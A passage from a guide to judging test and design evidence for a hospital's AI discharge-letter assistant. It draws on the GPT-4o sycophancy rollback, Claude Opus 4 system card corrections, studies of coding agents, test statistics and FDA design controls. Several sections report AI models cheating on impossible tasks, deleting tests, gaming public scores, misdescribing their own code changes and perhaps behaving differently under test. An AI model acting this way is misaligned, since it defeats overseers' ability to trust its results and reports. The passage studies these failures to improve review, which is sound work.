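On 25 April 2025 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It said in the release note that the update improved when the model saved memories and how well it solved problems in science and mathematics, and that "subtle changes" made it more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Four days later OpenAI announced it had reversed the update because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please.

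OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had changed how it used feedback, memory and newer data. For example, it had started rewarding the model in training for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

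OpenAI did not mention the thumbs-up reward in the release note. If it had, an outside reviewer might have asked whether people give a thumbs-up to flattery. OpenAI later admitted that its notes had not contained enough information. It had already written in August 2024 that describing how one version's responses differ from another's was a research question. Developers who can list their training changes may still not know how the model's behaviour changed until they measure it.

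A complete list of the changes would not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff knew about them and still approved the update. They tested the changes both separately and combined. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

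Rerunning the old tests is therefore only part of a change impact analysis. Somebody also had to ask what new behaviour the thumbs-up reward might encourage, and then write a test for it. Somebody has to consider how changes interact, too. The discharge company's 212 changelog entries form 22,366 pairs, too many to analyse one by one. The company can test the finished version as a whole and analyse in detail only the changes that affect the same behaviour, such as a shorter letter and fewer days of notes.

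OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, but concluded afterwards that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". That is a good default for any change that affects a model's training or instructions. In June 2025 OpenAI changed another model, o4-mini, to improve the length of its responses. Within a week it began to reverse the change because automated monitoring had detected more responses flagged for their content. An analyst looking only for effects on length would have missed this. A hospital can't rely only on monitoring after release, even when it catches problems this quickly, because one wrong letter could harm a patient.

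### Corrected numbers in the Claude Opus 4 system card

Evidence can go out of date even when the system stays the same. The changelog in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has an entry for 2 September 2025 that records corrected results for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks.

In this test, Anthropic gave the models programming tasks that they could not solve honestly, for example because one of the checks contained a bug. It measured how often they cheated, perhaps by writing a program that just returned the expected answer. It then repeated the test with an added instruction to write a general solution and report any impossible task. The table compares the results Anthropic published in May with the corrected ones.

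| Model and version of the card | Cheating without the instruction | Cheating with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May | 47% | 5% | 9.4 times |
| Opus 4, September | 51% | 19% | 2.7 times |
| Sonnet 4, May | 45% | 10% | 4.5 times |
| Sonnet 4, September | 51% | 7% | 7.3 times |

In May, Anthropic wrote under the results that the instruction had reduced cheating more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4, and that Opus 4 might therefore be easier to steer. In September it corrected the numbers but left this text unchanged. On the corrected numbers, Sonnet 4 responded better to the instruction, so the text now contradicts the results above it.

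Another figure may need correcting. In both versions, Anthropic reports that Opus 4 cheated 67% less than an older model on average across its tests. Averaging the six cheating rates in the May results gives a 68% reduction, close to the published figure. The same calculation with the September results gives 61%.

Anthropic deserves credit for making the correction traceable. It dated the change and gave the old and new figures in a footnote, where it attributed the smaller differences to a larger sample and the change for Opus 4 to an error. But Anthropic had already published the correct numbers on 5 August in a document about the next model, so two of its documents disagreed for four weeks.

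A safety case that cited the 5% figure would have needed revision even though Opus 4 itself had not changed. The writer should record the version of each report she cites and check for corrections before every release. When a number changes, she also has to find every conclusion that depended on it.

### Descriptions written by coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software, now often describe their own changes, usually in a pull request (a proposed code change with a title and an explanation). If a company builds its changelog from these descriptions, any errors in them will carry over into the changelog.

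*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents in popular public projects on GitHub. It found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406 of them, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, although some agents had small samples. The researchers also classified 432 partial or serious mismatches by hand. In 45% of these, the agent described changes it had not made, and in 22% it left significant changes out of the description.

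The true rate could be higher. Gong and colleagues used an automatic score that checks, for instance, whether an agent that mentions tests has edited any test files. On 600 pull requests that people also judged, the score found only 55% of the serious mismatches, and 26% of its flags were false alarms. It also can't tell whether an agent that edited the right file made the change it described, so an agent could write "the model no longer edits the medication block", edit the right file badly, and still receive a good score.

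On the other hand, projects rejected most of the mismatched pull requests, and rejected changes don't belong in a changelog. Of the 18,397 accepted pull requests, 115 (about 0.6%) had a serious mismatch. If each of the discharge company's 212 entries had the same chance of being wrong, the changelog would contain one or two wrong entries on average, with a 74% chance of at least one.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more reassuring. It uses language models to score how similar pull request descriptions are to the code, for both agents and humans. Agents scored slightly higher on average, 0.94 against 0.93 on one measure and 0.83 against 0.78 on another. But similarity is a weak test of whether a description is true, since "adds the allergy check" and "removes the allergy check" are about the same code. When Gong and colleagues used a different similarity model to detect mismatches,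 it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and over 90% of its flags in the hand-checked sample were false.

These studies suggest that a reviewer can use agents' descriptions to locate changes, but should check the important descriptions against the code. She might start with entries that claim to fix a safety problem, because if the fix was never made, the hazard remains while the file shows it as closed. She should also pick some edits from version control and look for them in the changelog, since checking only the changelog's entries can't reveal unlisted changes.

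## Working out what a number of passed tests shows

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. At a meeting of hospitals that used the machine, a quality assurance manager from its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), said that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When the users questioned him, he explained that he meant "2,700 hours of use".

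Leveson and Turner (1993) found in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that AECL had done only a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator and had mostly tested the machine as a whole. In 1986 an FDA reviewer complained that AECL apparently had no documented plan for testing the software. The first users' meeting was that year, after five of the six overdoses, so the 2,700 hours may have included some of the accidents.

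Carmakers cite field use as evidence for some parts, but hours of use can be evidence only if somebody would have noticed a failure. The Therac-20, an older machine, had software faults related to those in the Therac-25. Its hardware interlocks prevented injuries, so its record of use would have looked clean, and nobody recognised the faults until after the Therac-25 accidents.

AECL also relied on its testing in a 1983 safety analysis. It excluded any remaining software errors because, it said, "extensive testing" had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and did not justify the number.

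### What a bare count omits

The discharge company's report that 12,000 tests passed is better than a number of hours, since each test at least had a result. The reviewer still needs to know several things that the total leaves out, most of which the FDA would ask a device maker to report:

- What did each test check? Thousands of them might check only that the letter has a date.
- Which version did the company test?
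- What result did the testers expect, and who or what compared it with the letter?
- How many tests failed at first, and what did the team do about them?
- Which tests did the team remove or switch off, and why?

The fourth question matters because a team can make any set of tests pass by fixing one failure at a time. If 400 tests failed in March and the team corrected the assistant until they passed, the final run shows that those 400 cases now work, but it is much weaker evidence about similar cases that nobody tested. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a bad fix could reduce reliability by any amount. They think the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards without seeing it fail.

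### An upper limit on the failure rate

Suppose the answers are all good. The company ran 12,000 new tests on the released version, each test compared a whole letter with a correct one, and none failed. The reviewer can then calculate how often the assistant might still fail.

Call the chance that it gets a letter wrong p. If the tests are independent, the chance that N of them all pass is

(1 − p)ᴺ

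A high failure rate would make an unbroken run of passes very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ N

This reverses the earlier calculation of how many training episodes to sample for a rare fault. For 12,000 passes, the limit is 0.025%, or one letter in 4,000. If hospitals use the assistant 100,000 times a year, that is 25 wrong letters. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out 25.

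The limit applies only to the kind of failure the tests check for. If just 600 of the 12,000 tests check allergies, the limit for allergy errors is 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%, which is 500 letters a year.

The calculation also depends on three assumptions, and the first is that the tests are independent. Perhaps the company wrote 300 patient scenarios and had a language model reword each one 40 times, which also makes 12,000 tests. If the assistant handles a patient with two allergies correctly in one wording, it will probably do so in the other 39. A cautious reviewer would count only the 300 scenarios, which gives a limit of about 1%, or 1,000 wrong letters a year. The right limit is probably between 25 and 1,000. If the company kept its failed results, they can help the reviewer narrow this range. If all 40 wordings of a scenario usually failed together, she should count scenarios, but if they usually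 failed one at a time, she can give some credit for the rewordings.

The second assumption is that the judge assessed the letters correctly. If the judge is another language model that misses half of all wrong letters, the limit doubles.

| What the reviewer believes about the tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong letters a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 independent tests, none failed | 0.025% | 25 |
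| 12,000 independent tests, one failed | 0.04% | 40 |
| 12,000 independent tests, none failed, but the judge misses half of all failures | 0.05% | 50 |
| 300 independent scenarios, each reworded 40 times, none failed | 1% | 1,000 |

The third assumption is that the tests match the operational profile, which is the mix of situations the assistant meets in real use and how often each occurs. This assumption can do the most damage if it is false. Suppose in 5% of discharges a doctor changes a prescription after the assistant has drafted the letter, and none of the 300 scenarios includes this. The assistant could get all 5,000 of those letters wrong each year and still pass all 12,000 tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that reliability varies a great deal from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. A hospital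 with many kidney patients, whose doses change often, should therefore be careful with results from a hospital that has few.

### Failures too rare to test for

Even tests with no failures support only modest claims about reliability. If AECL really had tested the Therac-25 for 2,700 hours without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate would have been 3 ÷ 2,700, or about one failure in 900 hours of operation.

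*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) estimates that testing the most critical aircraft software would take 114,155 years. The estimate assumes that the software must fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights and that testers run ten copies at once. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

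Most of the difficulty comes from how often flight software has to act. Butler and Finelli assumed ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight contains 360,000 chances to fail. For a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, they calculated a test time of only 1.32 years. They add that the tester must decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

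The discharge company would have this problem. It would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure to show that the assistant gets at most one letter in 100,000 wrong. A computer could draft that many letters fairly quickly, but if a pharmacist needed five minutes to check each one, the checking would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 15 years of full-time work.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect next. If she knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

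t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 12,000 independent passes, there is an even chance that the next 12,000 letters, which the hospitals will write in about six weeks, will contain at least one error. The chance of a year without a wrong letter is 12,000 ÷ 112,000, or 11%. If she counts only the 300 scenarios, that chance falls to 0.3%.

These odds are poor partly because the observer initially considers a very unreliable program as likely as a good one. A reviewer who has read the code may have reason to start with a higher opinion of it. But Littlewood and Strigini show that nearly all her confidence in very high reliability would then have to come from that opinion rather than from the tests. A good development process doesn't provide enough confidence either. If a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable program ten times out of ten, and the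 reviewer knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that it succeeds the eleventh time is only 11/12, or about 92%.

Fixing faults as they appear makes a system more reliable, but the gains shrink as testing goes on. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The gains shrink because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

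Standards recognise the problem but do not solve it. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level. However, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard states that such high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Coverage and mutation testing

A company may also report its coverage, the share of the program's code that runs during the tests. Low coverage is a useful warning, since a test can't find a fault in code it never runs. High coverage is harder to interpret, because a test can run a faulty line without checking its result.

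Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew random sets of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on up to 3,000 tests from each program's existing tests, with 1,000 sets of each size and 31,000 sets in all. They measured each set's coverage and how many faults it caught.

To get enough faults, they used mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a missing instruction. It then runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is "killed" if any test fails, and the share of mutants killed is a measure of the tests' strength. One mutant of the discharge assistant might skip the last medicine in the list. If all 12,000 tests still pass, none of them can detect that fault.

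Sets with higher coverage killed more mutants, but mostly because they contained more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and strength became low to moderate. For the program Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, and for Apache POI, from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the set. Stricter kinds of coverage, including one close to what aviation rules require for the most critical software, predicted strength hardly any better than counting the lines that ran.

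Holmes later co-wrote a paper criticising this method. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that comparing random sets of equal size is misleading, partly because developers don't choose tests at random until they have 100. The comparison can also hide a strong relationship between test strength and fault detection. In one example, a random tenth of the available tests would catch a real fault 91% of the time. With so few misses, even a perfect measure of test strength could reach a correlation of only 0.56.

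Chen and colleagues instead picked tests one at a time, keeping each test that increased coverage or killed another mutant, and checked whether the resulting sets caught 231 real faults. Both methods did better than picking the same number of tests at random. Choosing by coverage stopped helping sooner, because eventually there was no new code left to run, while adding tests that killed more mutants continued to help. So coverage is a reasonable guide for a developer deciding what to test next, but a reviewer judging a finished set of tests learns more from the mutants it kills.

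The number of tests also has some value as evidence. In the 2014 study, larger sets of tests generally killed more mutants, but all the sets were drawn from the same developers' tests. Counts from different authors are much harder to compare. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports that three AI agents wrote an average of 299, 162 and 47 tests per project, and killed 0.09, 0.13 and 0.37 mutants per test, respectively. The agent that wrote the fewest tests therefore killed about four times as many mutants per test as the agent that wrote the most. Human developers averaged 263 tests per project, and the study classed about 11% of them as vacuous, compared with between 8% and 14% for the agents.

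One drawback of mutation testing is that some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them and somebody has to identify them by hand. Inozemtseva and Holmes avoided this work by assuming that any mutant the full set of tests missed behaved like the original, which for one program meant 35% of its mutants.

It also works on code, so it would suit the part of the assistant that copies the medication block better than it would suit the language model. For the model's text, the reviewer can instead take 50 correct letters, remove an allergy from some and change a dose in others, and give them to the person or program that judged the 12,000 tests. If the judge misses ten of the 50, it may have missed a fifth of the real errors too, and she should raise her upper limit on the failure rate by a quarter.

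### Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

Coding agents often write the tests for their own code. An agent that has misunderstood the requirements can write a wrong program and a wrong test that the program passes.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's own tests reveal. The researchers gave ten coding agents 73 tasks. Each task asked for one software feature in two to ten stages, and each stage built on the agent's earlier code. The agents could write and run whatever tests they liked. After each stage, the researchers ran hidden tests without telling the agent the results.

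In 74% of stages, the last test the agent ran passed. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. It follows that the agent's last test passed in about 77% of the stages where the code was right and about 70% where it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, lower than the reviewer's guess of 1.19 for Record 17. For the strongest agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, the code was right 68.6% of the time after a pass and 68.1% after a fail.

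In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failed test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before, but it had checked this on the original code in only 23 of them. More thorough tests helped a little. When an agent's tests addressed every requirement, the code was right in 55% of stages, against 42% when they addressed only some. Often the agent had tested the right behaviour but expected the wrong result.

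The setting was hard because nobody corrected the agents between stages, as a colleague normally would. The hidden tests were also strict. In 18% of the failed stages they could not run, often because the agent had left out something they needed or defined it differently. The agents' own tests might look more informative in easier work.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tried an easier setting. An agent wrote three small, precisely specified web services, five times each, and its code was correct in all 15 cases. To check whether the agent's tests would catch later faults, the researchers ran them on versions of the code with 46 deliberate faults. The tests caught 85% of the faults on average. Tests by a second copy of the same model, which had not seen the first one's work when it began writing them, caught 95%.

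The first agent's code handled the subtle cases correctly, but the agent had not tested them. For example, the code would not charge a user twice for a repeated payment request, even if they had logged in again, but no test covered a repeated request after a new login. The discharge company could have the same gap without knowing it, and the next update might break something that no test covers.

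A model from another company caught only 85%, no more than the original agent. This is a little surprising, since the reviewer has so far had good reason to prefer evidence from different sources. But Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and the other company's model may simply have been worse at testing. The extra checking also produced false alarms. If the failures had been accepted without checking, the second copy's tests would have blocked the release of a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Six of these false alarms came from a mistake in the researchers' test software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed. The other eight remained after the researchers corrected it.

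*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compares tests written by agents with tests written by people. The agents' tests were not dramatically weaker in what they checked, but the researchers' tool did not recognise the form of 11.6% of the agents' checks, against 1.5% of the human ones. A reviewer would have to work out by hand whether those checks do anything.

Agents also use more mocks, which are simple stand-ins for real components. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' changes to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other changes. A mock of the hospital's prescribing system might always return a complete list. The assistant could pass thousands of tests with it and still fail the first time the real system returns an incomplete list.

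### Agents that aim for the score

An agent can make tests pass without doing the task, as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did when Anthropic gave them programming tasks they could not solve honestly. Sion and April describe two other benchmarks in which agents behaved similarly. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the written requirements, so an agent that passes must have cheated. Some agents deleted tests. SpecBench compares an agent's results on tests it can see with its results on hidden tests. The best agents passed nearly all the visible tests but still failed hidden ones, in some cases because their programs had memorised the test inputs. The gap between visible and hidden test results was wider for larger programs.

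*Chasing the Public Score* (2026) looked at data analysis tasks in which agents could see a public score while a private score measured their actual performance. Agents exploited the public score in 403 of 1,326 runs, about 30%. Twelve of the 13 agents did this at least once, and more capable agents did it more often. A company that moves to a more capable agent therefore can't assume its test results have become more trustworthy.

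The reviewer can look for this in the version control history. She should read any change in which an agent edited the code and also removed a test or altered its expected result. Some of these changes will be legitimate, because requirements change. The company can also keep a set of tests where the agent can't read them, and compare the pass rates. If the assistant passes 100% of the visible tests and 90% of the hidden ones, the 12,000 passes are weak evidence of how it will do on a ward.

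### Models that recognise a test

The discharge assistant's language model may also be able to tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this inside six models. The researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activity while the model read prompts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for every model told them apart more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

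This shows that the models hold information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but not that they act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats these as separate questions and also examines whether a model is reacting to a prompt's purpose or only to its format. Its main conclusion is that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

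If a model behaves more carefully in tests, the 3 ÷ N limit applies only to its behaviour in tests, and running more tests won't change that. Invented patients are easy to spot because they may have names like "Test Patient 12", neat notes without abbreviations, and exactly one problem each.

The company could avoid most of this by using real discharges. For a few weeks, the assistant would draft a letter for each patient, but the doctors would still write and send their own. A pharmacist could then check 2,000 randomly chosen drafts. If all were correct, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.15%, or 150 wrong letters a year. That is six times the limit of 25 from the company's 12,000 tests, but the drafts would include late prescription changes as often as they occur on the wards, and the model's input would contain few signs that anyone was checking.

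## How medical device makers and regulators use design records

The FDA has required device makers to keep design records since 1997, so it has far more experience with them than any AI regulator. Suppose the discharge company wants to sell its assistant in the United States, and the FDA treats the product as a medical device. Two groups of FDA staff might then read the company's records. Reviewers would decide before the product went on sale whether it was safe and effective. Investigators would visit the company to check whether it had adequate procedures and followed them.

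### Design controls

In 1978, the FDA began to regulate how companies manufacture medical devices. The Safe Medical Devices Act later authorised it to regulate design as well, and the resulting rules, known as design controls, took effect on 1 June 1997, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*. Design controls divide the design work into steps, and the maker has to document each one.

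| Step | What the maker does | Example for the discharge assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Turns the needs of users and patients into requirements | The doses in a signed letter must match the prescribing system |
| Outputs | Produces a design that meets the requirements | The specification and code for the medication block |
| Review | Looks for problems in the design at planned stages | A pharmacist asks what happens if a prescription changes late |
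| Verification | Checks that the outputs meet the inputs | Testers compare medication blocks with the prescribing system |
| Validation | Checks that the product meets users' needs in real or simulated use | Ward doctors use the assistant, and family doctors prescribe from its letters in a trial |
| Transfer | Makes sure that the product it supplies matches the design | The company confirms that hospitals receive the version it tested |
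| Changes | Assesses each change before putting it into effect | The company decides which tests to repeat after editing the model's instructions |

Verification and validation are easy to confuse, but a product can pass one and fail the other. Suppose the company had written the requirement as "the doses must match the prescribing system when the assistant drafts the letter". The software could meet this requirement and pass verification. Validation on a ward should show that doctors sometimes change a prescription after the draft, so the requirement was wrong.

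The maker kept the results in a design history file, which recorded how it had designed the device. The old regulation was particularly strict about inputs, which a designated person had to approve with a date and signature. The maker also needed a way to resolve requirements that were incomplete, ambiguous or in conflict.

Record 17 would fit in this file between the inputs and the outputs, because it explains why the company chose a fixed block to meet the requirement about doses. But none of the steps in the table depends on such an explanation, so a company could probably complete a satisfactory file without mentioning any of the options it rejected.

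### What changed on 2 February 2026

On that date the FDA replaced most of its own wording with ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality management systems. The FDA considers the new requirements, taken as a whole, substantially similar to the old ones. The term "design controls" no longer appears in the regulation, but the steps remain in clause 7.3 of the standard.

| | Before 2 February 2026 | Since then |
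|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Quality System Regulation | Quality Management System Regulation |
| Rules on design | Design controls, in the regulation's own text | Clause 7.3 of ISO 13485 |
| File of design records | Design history file | Design and development file |
| Method of inspection | Quality System Inspection Technique | Compliance Program 7382.850 |
| Reports of internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews | Exempt from inspection | Open to inspection |

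The FDA confirms the last two rows in its questions and answers, *Quality Management System Regulation*. Investigators may also read records that a company wrote before the change. An ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a company from inspection.

For a reviewer of records, the most important change may be that internal audit reports are no longer exempt from FDA inspection. Under an older FDA inspection guide, investigators could check whether a company had an audit procedure but could not see the results. An internal auditor could therefore criticise the company without supplying evidence to its regulator. Investigators can now ask for the report, so some auditors may write more cautiously.

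The FDA responds that companies already had to show these reports to other regulators. An FDA official also said that investigators need a reason to open the reports, such as a failure in risk management, according to *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. The lawyer who chaired the session still called the change huge.

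### What an inspection covers

Investigators now follow the FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (Compliance Program 7382.850, 2026). It groups the requirements into six areas. One of these, design and development, has 12 elements, including inputs, verification, validation and the design file.

The number of elements an investigator examines depends on the company's inspection history. If the company has never been inspected, she must examine at least seven of the 12, and she covers the rules on the design file through a separate check on product changes. If an earlier inspection went reasonably well, she may need to choose only one element from each area. She could then follow the programme by studying the company's design reviews without opening its validation records. So when a company offers a clean inspection as evidence, a reviewer should ask which elements the investigator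 examined.

FDA investigators list their findings on a form called the FDA 483. The FDA tells them not to use it for observations about whether a particular design is adequate, safe or effective. On design, they may write only about whether the company's procedures are adequate and whether it followed them. For the highest-risk devices, which need the FDA's full premarket approval, an investigator who doubts the design must discuss it with the reviewers and collect the documents.

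This division of labour is sensible because an investigator who spends a few days at a company can't redo its engineering. It also means that a clean inspection is evidence about the company's process, and supports a claim about the doses in the letters only indirectly.

The FDA does not routinely inspect makers of Class I devices, the lowest US risk class, and most of these devices need no premarket review. Makers of Class I devices automated with software must still follow the design rules, but a hospital can't assume that anyone at the FDA has read the resulting file.

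### Warning letters about missing records

When the FDA finds serious violations during an inspection, it may send the company a warning letter, which it publishes. The letters below predate the 2026 change, so they cite the old regulation.

Mectronic, an Italian company, makes laser and radio-frequency devices that heat tissue to relieve pain. Its written design procedure listed all the steps and required staff to document them. In February 2025, an investigator read three of its design history files. According to the FDA's *Mectronic Medicale S.R.L* (2025), the files contained short statements or phrases about what had happened in each phase, with no objective evidence that anyone had done the work.

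The FDA concluded that the devices were "adulterated", which in this part of the letter means that the company's methods broke the manufacturing rules. The FDA can establish this without showing that a device is faulty. It raised separate concerns about the devices themselves, including a skin temperature limit of 50°C, even though temperatures above 45°C risk burns.

Mectronic's internal audits could not have reassured a reviewer either. The company required auditors to be independent of the areas they audited, but its manager for administration, finance and quality had audited their own areas of responsibility. The 2023 audit covered the whole quality system.

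In an earlier case, Curewave Lasers had a procedure specifying which forms staff should use for design inputs and outputs. According to the FDA's *Curewave Lasers LLC* (2019), the company documented neither for its Medicore device. A reviewer who read only the procedures of these two companies might have judged both favorably.

The case of NeuroSync, which makes a virtual reality headset for assessing eye movements, is closer to the problem with Record 17 because the company had written down a protection. Its software specification required the product to warn the user and withhold the results when the data were too poor. RAPS (2025) reports that the company had not tested whether the product did this. The warning may have worked, but the specification was not evidence that it did.

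The FDA can discover such a gap long after a product goes on sale. It cleared an iPhone heart monitor made by Cardiac Designs in March 2013. In October 2015 it told Cardiac Designs that the company had no records showing that the app's software had been validated, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cites iPhone App for Design Validation Failure* (2015). A reviewer shouldn't treat clearance as proof that such records exist.

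*MedCon* (Craven, 2025) reports that FDA officials at a 2025 conference named missing documentation for software changes as a common problem in premarket reviews. A letter to Happiest Baby, which makes infant sleep sacks, concerned design changes that the company had justified "based on equivalency to prior testing". FDA Law Blog's *Small Sleep Sacks, Big Compliance Lessons* advises companies to verify or validate a change made in response to a safety complaint before distributing it.

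These letters cover only companies the FDA caught, so they don't show how often design files are empty. The officials at the conference said the great majority of companies largely comply.

### The records in a software submission

In its 2023 guidance on software, the FDA lists the documents that it generally needs before a device goes on sale. The list is a recommendation, and a company may propose another way of meeting the law. The FDA recommends a fuller set of documents, called the Enhanced level, if a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, and the Basic level otherwise. Its examples put a blood pressure monitor at Basic and a pacemaker at Enhanced.

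The company must judge this risk before counting any protections, so it can't use Record 17, which keeps the model away from the doses, to argue that the discharge assistant belongs at Basic. It might still argue for Basic on the grounds that a doctor reads every letter. The FDA does put one concussion test at Basic, partly because doctors use it only as an aid, but that test is for mild injuries. A wrong insulin dose can kill, so Enhanced looks like the right level.

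| Record | Basic level | Enhanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management file | Plan, risk assessment and report | The same |
| Requirements specification | What the software must do | The same |
| Design specification | The company keeps it, and the FDA may ask for it | The company submits it |
| Test reports | A summary of all testing, with detailed results for the whole system | Detailed results for single components and their connections too |
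| Version history | Every tested version, with its date and changes | The same |
| Unresolved anomalies | Every known defect that remains, with its effect on safety | The same |

The version history begins with the first version the company put under design controls and ends with any differences between the tested and released versions. The company should also mark the versions that the FDA has already cleared. Suppose the discharge company's last line reads "3.4: shorter instructions to the model since the tested version; no effect on safety". This line has the right form, but the reviewer should ask how the company knows that the shorter instructions don't affect safety.

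The FDA wants test reports to show expected results beside the observed ones, and the expected results should come from the requirements. If a tester or coding agent instead copies them from what the program already does, the program will pass the tests whatever its faults.

An unresolved anomaly is a defect that the company knows about and has decided not to fix. The record of each anomaly should describe the defect, how it was found, its cause if known, its effect on safety, and the reason for not fixing it. Where appropriate, the record should also include a workaround for users.

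This may be the most useful record in the submission for a product built on a language model. If the assistant leaves an important finding out of one letter in 500, the company may not know why and may have no reliable fix. The omission still counts as an anomaly, because the FDA defines one as any departure from what users need or the requirements specify. A company that submitted an empty anomaly list for such a product would need to justify it.

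The design specification describes how the software will meet its requirements. The FDA expects it to have guided the programmers, leaving them few decisions to improvise. It warns that design files written after the work could raise doubts about whether the company controls its design process. This is nearly the opposite of Parnas and Clements's advice to write the documents that a rational team would have produced. The FDA accepts projects that work in small steps without a complete plan at the start, and requirements in the form of user stories or screen sketches, provided that the file is updated as the work proceeds.

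For a device that uses machine learning, the company should also describe the model, where, when and how its data was collected, and what the company did about bias. The discharge company bought its language model, so it may not be able to describe how the data was collected. The model seems to fit the FDA's definition of off-the-shelf software, which is a generally available component whose development the device maker does not fully control. The FDA may ask for more information about such components.

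### From hazard to requirement to test

The FDA wants to be able to follow each hazard to the measures that control it and the tests of those measures. It suggests giving every item a number. For the discharge assistant, one trace might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| HAZ-007, hazard | The letter gives an old dose, and the family doctor prescribes it |
| SRS-031, requirement | The doses in a signed letter match the prescribing system at the time of signing |
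| SDS-044, design | The software refreshes the medication block when the doctor signs, and blocks signing if the prescribing system is offline |
| UT-112, test of one component | The code copies a list of 30 medicines without altering it |
| INT-038, test of connected components | The code reports an error when the prescribing system does not answer |
| SYS-015, test of the whole system | A tester changes a dose after the draft, signs the letter and finds the new dose |

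Even a reviewer who doesn't understand software would notice a gap in the table, such as HAZ-007 having no system test. A complete table is harder to judge, because each link means only that somebody thought the two items belonged together. The reviewer should open SYS-015 and check that the tester changed the dose after the draft, because the trace would look just as complete if the tester had changed it before.

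The FDA asks the company to verify that each control exists and that it reduces the risk. The three tests in the table mainly check that the controls exist. To check that the refresh reduces the risk, the company could count wrong doses in signed letters with and without it. The company should also check whether a control creates a new hazard. For example, blocking the signature when the prescribing system is offline could delay a letter that the family doctor needs that afternoon.

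The FDA prefers controls that change the design, followed by protective measures such as an automatic stop, and then warnings or training. Record 17 describes a design change. If the company had only told doctors to check the medicines carefully, the reviewer would need to ask why it could not change the design or add a protective measure.

The FDA also warns companies against assigning unrealistically low probabilities to software failures, a mistake the makers of the Therac-25 made. When nobody can estimate the probability well and a worst-case assumption is appropriate, the FDA recommends setting it to 1, so that the company assumes the software will fail and addresses the consequences.

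### What IEC 62304 and ISO 14971 add

Much of this vocabulary comes from two international standards that the FDA recognises. IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical software, including how a company plans development, controls versions and maintains the software after release. It sorts software into three safety classes by the harm the software could contribute to, and requires more work for the higher classes.

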